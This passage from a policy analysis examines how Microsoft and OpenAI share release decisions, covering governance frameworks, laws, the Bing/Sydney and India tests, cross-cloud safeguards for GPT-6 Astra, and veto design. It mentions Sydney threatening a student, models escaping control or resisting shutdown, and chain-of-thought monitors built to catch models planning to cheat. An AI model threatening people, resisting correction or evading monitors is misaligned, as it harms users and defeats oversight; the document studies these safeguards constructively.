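The 2025 wording left some doubt about whether the testing rules covered OpenAI's models. Microsoft promised to run the first tests on any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, that it otherwise expected to have them, or that took more than 10²⁶ FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations) to pre-train. Read literally, these criteria could include a model that OpenAI had trained and Microsoft planned to use. But Microsoft introduced them as a way of assessing its own most advanced models.

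Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is clearer, and now describes itself as governing "first party frontier model development", which means models Microsoft develops itself. Its tests apply to another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, it assumes 10²⁵ FLOPs, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

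That is an enormous amount of fine-tuning. Suppose that a developer pre-trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, and a partner then fine-tunes it on 100,000 sample conversations of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. If every token costs the same to process, the partner's share of the original computing is

(3 × 100,000 × 1,000) ÷ 10,000,000,000,000 = 0.00003

or 0.003%. The partner would need about 11,000 times as much computing to reach a third. Training on human ratings costs more for each example, because the model also has to generate replies, but it would still have to grow enormously to count.

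The threshold makes sense for the dangers on Microsoft's list, since a small amount of fine-tuning is less likely to give a model a new ability to design weapons. But it is a poor guide to how a chatbot treats people, because even harmless-looking training examples can make a model more malicious, as the persona vector experiments showed. If Microsoft hurriedly tuned Sydney on sample dialogues, as Gwern proposed, the tuning would almost certainly have stayed far below the threshold.

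Other Microsoft procedures cover what this framework leaves out. The company's general AI programme applies to every model and system it develops and deploys. Microsoft wrote in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* that its pre-deployment review had covered every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* for 2026 also describes a central check before release that teams have dealt with the risks.

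Microsoft rewrote its Responsible AI Standard for the 2026 report and separated the duties of developers from those of deployers. The deployer's chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft obtains from other companies and uses itself. Staff must assess the supplier's documentation, look for risks specific to the intended use, monitor feedback and incidents after launch, and tell users about the application's limits. Bing Chat would not fit this chapter neatly, because Microsoft built the application and only the model came from outside. The last two duties match what went wrong in India, where a customer service representative did not recognise a complaint about the chatbot and it is unclear what users had been told.

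In September 2026, The Indian Express reported in *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* that the code would require the company's AI never to resist correction or shutdown. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the company would use it "to train the models that we build". Such a rule would have been useful against Sydney, the Bing chatbot that threatened a student for publishing its instructions, but the code applies to Microsoft's in-house models and Sydney ran on an OpenAI model.

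### Governments and their reach

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the company that provides a general-purpose model and the company that builds a product with it, so neither can leave them all to the other. In 2025 the EU added a code of practice for general-purpose AI. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

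These laws already affect what companies promise. Microsoft now runs its first tests on any model covered by the frontier-model requirements of such laws, whereas in 2025 it used its own criteria. At the same time, it added two dangers to its list, a model escaping human control and a model manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour at scale, but it has not yet set risk levels for either. It also promised to publish important changes to the framework within 30 days and to report serious incidents to regulators as appropriate.

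Rules for frontier models focus on disasters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, includes among its systemic risks a model that contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Its definition covers the "use, or deployment" of OpenAI's most advanced models and is not limited to OpenAI's own products, so in principle it could cover a partner's release. Sydney did nothing close to that scale of harm, and a company could comply fully with rules like these and still release a chatbot that insults people.

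US President Trump signed an executive order on access to new models on 2 June 2026. According to Mint, frontier developers must open their advanced models and applications to the White House 30 days before selling them. Industry participants objected to an earlier proposal that would have allowed 90 days. Microsoft welcomed the final order.

India, where the first of the four releases took place, had no comprehensive AI law in June 2026, and Mint described one as still some distance away. In April the government had set up a group of ministries to study AI's effects on jobs, education and young users, and it was considering firmer rules. Sarah Bird, the Microsoft executive who had explained Bing's safeguards at the 2023 launch, told Mint that Microsoft supported regulation in India. She said the company preferred to build products for the whole world because most countries' rules share a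 common core.

### The India test and the Bing launch under present rules

Suppose both releases happened today under the same circumstances. Microsoft has a copy of an unreleased OpenAI model, tests it with some Bing users in India late in the year, and opens a preview in many countries the following 7 February.

| Rule | India test | Bing launch |
|---|---|---|
| DSB approval, if the 2023 wording still applies | Needed before the first user sees the model, if a test counts as a deployment | Needed before 7 February |
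| Microsoft's 2025 framework | Arguably tests by Microsoft beforehand, because it expected the model to surpass existing ones | The same |
| Microsoft's 2026 framework | No tests required for another company's model with light fine-tuning | The same |
| Microsoft's general review | Review before release; a small trial is a doubtful case | Review before 7 February |
| OpenAI's review by stages | Review before external deployment, if OpenAI treats a partner's test as its own | The same |
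| US order of June 2026, as Mint describes it | Doubtful, since the test is abroad and may not be a commercial release | White House access by 8 January |
| EU AI Act | Unlikely to apply to a test confined to India | Duties for both companies, if the preview reaches EU users |
| Indian AI law | No comprehensive law | No comprehensive law |

The India column has more doubtful entries because most of these rules begin at "release" or "deployment", and a small trial may not count as either. OpenAI's stages are the most helpful for classifying the trial. Members of the public were using the model, so it was neither in a research environment nor limited to employees, which leaves only external deployment. But Microsoft held a copy of the model, and a review that OpenAI requires of itself works only if the model cannot reach the public in any other way.

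California's and New York's laws would raise the same question about tests, because each law's reach depends on how it defines deployment. Their territorial limits also matter, since a state has a much stronger claim to regulate a chatbot that its residents can use than an experiment on people in India. The Bing preview reached testers in more than 169 countries, so Microsoft would have had difficulty arguing that any of these governments had no interest in it.

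The deadline under the US order would also depend on which company's release it is counted from. Thirty days before the Bing launch was 8 January 2023. Thirty days before OpenAI released GPT-4 was 12 February, five days after Bing had opened. If the order applied only to the developer's release, the government would have first seen the model when the public was already using it. Mint's account mentions applications as well as models, which favours the earlier date.

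The present rules would have required more people to review GPT-4 before users in India or the United States had access, but even a full assessment might well have approved it. OpenAI's outside experts found that the model gave limited help with weapons research. That resembles Microsoft's medium rating, which covers models that give someone who is already an expert some help with a known threat. Microsoft allows models with that rating to be released with its ordinary safeguards.

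These rules might have changed how the India test was run. Microsoft lists sharing models with "defined groups of trusted users" before general availability as one of its safeguards for models with new abilities. The Bing waiting list loosely resembled this, but in India the chatbot seems to have simply appeared for some Bing users.

### GPT-6 Astra on other companies' clouds

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and offered it through Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock as well as directly. It is a useful current case because the same model reaches customers through three companies, and a safeguard that one of them runs does not automatically follow the model to the others. Where a safeguard operates determines whether it travels:

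| Safeguard | Where it operates | Does it reach customers of another cloud? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | In the model's weights | Yes, unless later fine-tuning weakens it |
| Classifiers that check requests and replies | In the software around the model | Only if the company running the service installs them |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions | In the service's records | Only if that company monitors them or shares them with OpenAI |
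| Checks on who may use the model | In each company's account system | Only if each company applies the same checks |
| System prompt and limits on tools | In the customer's own product | No; each customer writes its own |

Refusal training is therefore the most portable part of Astra's protection. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it relies mainly on sealed environments and monitoring during research, when it is less sure of a model's behaviour. As more people gain access, it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Alignment is part of the model and moves with it, but a second cloud company has to reproduce the surrounding controls.

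Monitoring is the hardest safeguard to reproduce when another company hosts the model. OpenAI described monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before acting, to catch it planning to cheat or break its limits. Someone has to run those monitors on customer traffic, but business customers may have chosen a particular cloud partly to keep their data away from other companies. OpenAI wrote that it now monitors its frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal uses with tools. That wording leaves room for exceptions among outside customers, plausibly including those who use the models through a partner's cloud.

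If Microsoft kept up the practice it reported in 2025, it also reviewed Astra before Azure customers could use it. That would be a useful second check, because the reviewers could test the filters and account rules that Microsoft runs. It would not help Bedrock customers, so Amazon would have to do the same work for them.

OpenAI has since used its own power to hold a model back. It said in the November post that it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, a decision it did not get to make for GPT-4 in 2022. Withholding a model is most effective if no partner can release it first. Under the 2025 contract, Microsoft has rights to models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. If Microsoft has a working copy of this one, OpenAI's decision would again depend partly on Microsoft's cooperation.

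### Who should hold the veto

One reason to give the lab that trained a model a say in its release is that the lab has seen early versions, knows which problems it has not fixed, and can compare the model with unreleased successors. OpenAI's reported warning before the Bing launch was right, but the company had no clear power to insist on a delay. A model's dangerous abilities are also present in every product that uses it, so a partner that reviews only its own product may miss what people can do with the model elsewhere.

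Microsoft answers that the model is only part of what people use, which is why it reviews the product separately. The Sydney episode supports this, because several of its causes were probably things Microsoft had added: the hidden instructions, the search results about Sydney, and chats with no length limit. OpenAI's reviewers could have approved the bare model in good faith without seeing any of these. The company that runs the product can also act fastest when something goes wrong, as Microsoft did when it limited chats to five turns.

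Commercial interest makes both companies unreliable judges of safety. In February 2023, Microsoft wanted to beat Google, and OpenAI had ChatGPT to protect. A veto on safety grounds would have let OpenAI delay a rival product until its own model was ready. The conflict is sharper now that the two companies sell competing models. If OpenAI had such a veto and used it, Microsoft would have reason to suspect its motives even when the concern was real.

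Two vetoes would catch more than one. Suppose that 2% of proposed launches involve a model with a dangerous ability, and another 10% involve a fault that comes from the product. Suppose also that the lab catches 80% of dangerous abilities but only 20% of product faults, and that the partner does the reverse. These are the shares of all launches that would go ahead with an undetected problem:

| Who can block a launch | Dangerous ability | Product fault | Total |
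|---|---|---|---|
| Lab only | 0.4% | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| Partner only | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Either one | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Giving the partner the veto stops more problems overall, but giving it to the lab lets through a quarter as many dangerous abilities. Requiring both companies to approve does best on both measures but blocks more sound launches. If each company wrongly refuses one sound launch in ten, together they refuse 19%. These figures assume that the two reviews are independent. If the lab's reviewers rely on documents written by the partner's launch team, as the DSB's members may have, the second veto adds much less protection.

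Microsoft's conduct as a lab suggests that it would not want to approve every partner's product. Its MAI models are also due to appear on platforms run by other companies, including Fireworks AI and Baseten. Microsoft documents its models' abilities and limits, sets terms of use, and monitors for abuse. It leaves the companies that build on its models to evaluate risks that depend on how they use them. This is practical when a model has thousands of customers, because no lab could study each product. It is less suitable for a single large partner that has a copy of an unreleased model and can release it to millions of people.

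A third option is to let someone outside both companies decide. Microsoft told the UK government in 2023 that it supported a globally coordinated licensing system for developing and deploying highly capable models. In October 2026 its president, Brad Smith, called for "real and effective safety standards" that the public could trust (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Microsoft has also joined other companies in giving its models to government testers (ITPro, *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*). A regulator has no rival chatbot to protect, but it knows less than either company about the model and the product, and it would be slow. One country's regulator also could not easily have stopped a test in another.

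The best way to divide release decisions probably depends on what each company can undo. A lab that hands over a model's weights cannot reliably get them back, so it has good reason to demand a veto over a partner's first public test of an unreleased model, however small. After that, the partner is the better judge of each product because it can change or withdraw the product within hours. To make it harder for the lab to use its veto against a competitor, the contract could allow vetoes only for safety reasons given in writing and set a deadline for the decision.

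A lab can use such a veto only if it knows that a launch is planned. In 2022 some OpenAI staff seem to have learned of the India test only after it had begun, when a vote could no longer prevent it. A rule requiring partners to notify the lab before any member of the public uses an unreleased model would be easy to follow, and it would cover tests, previews and launches without having to define deployment.
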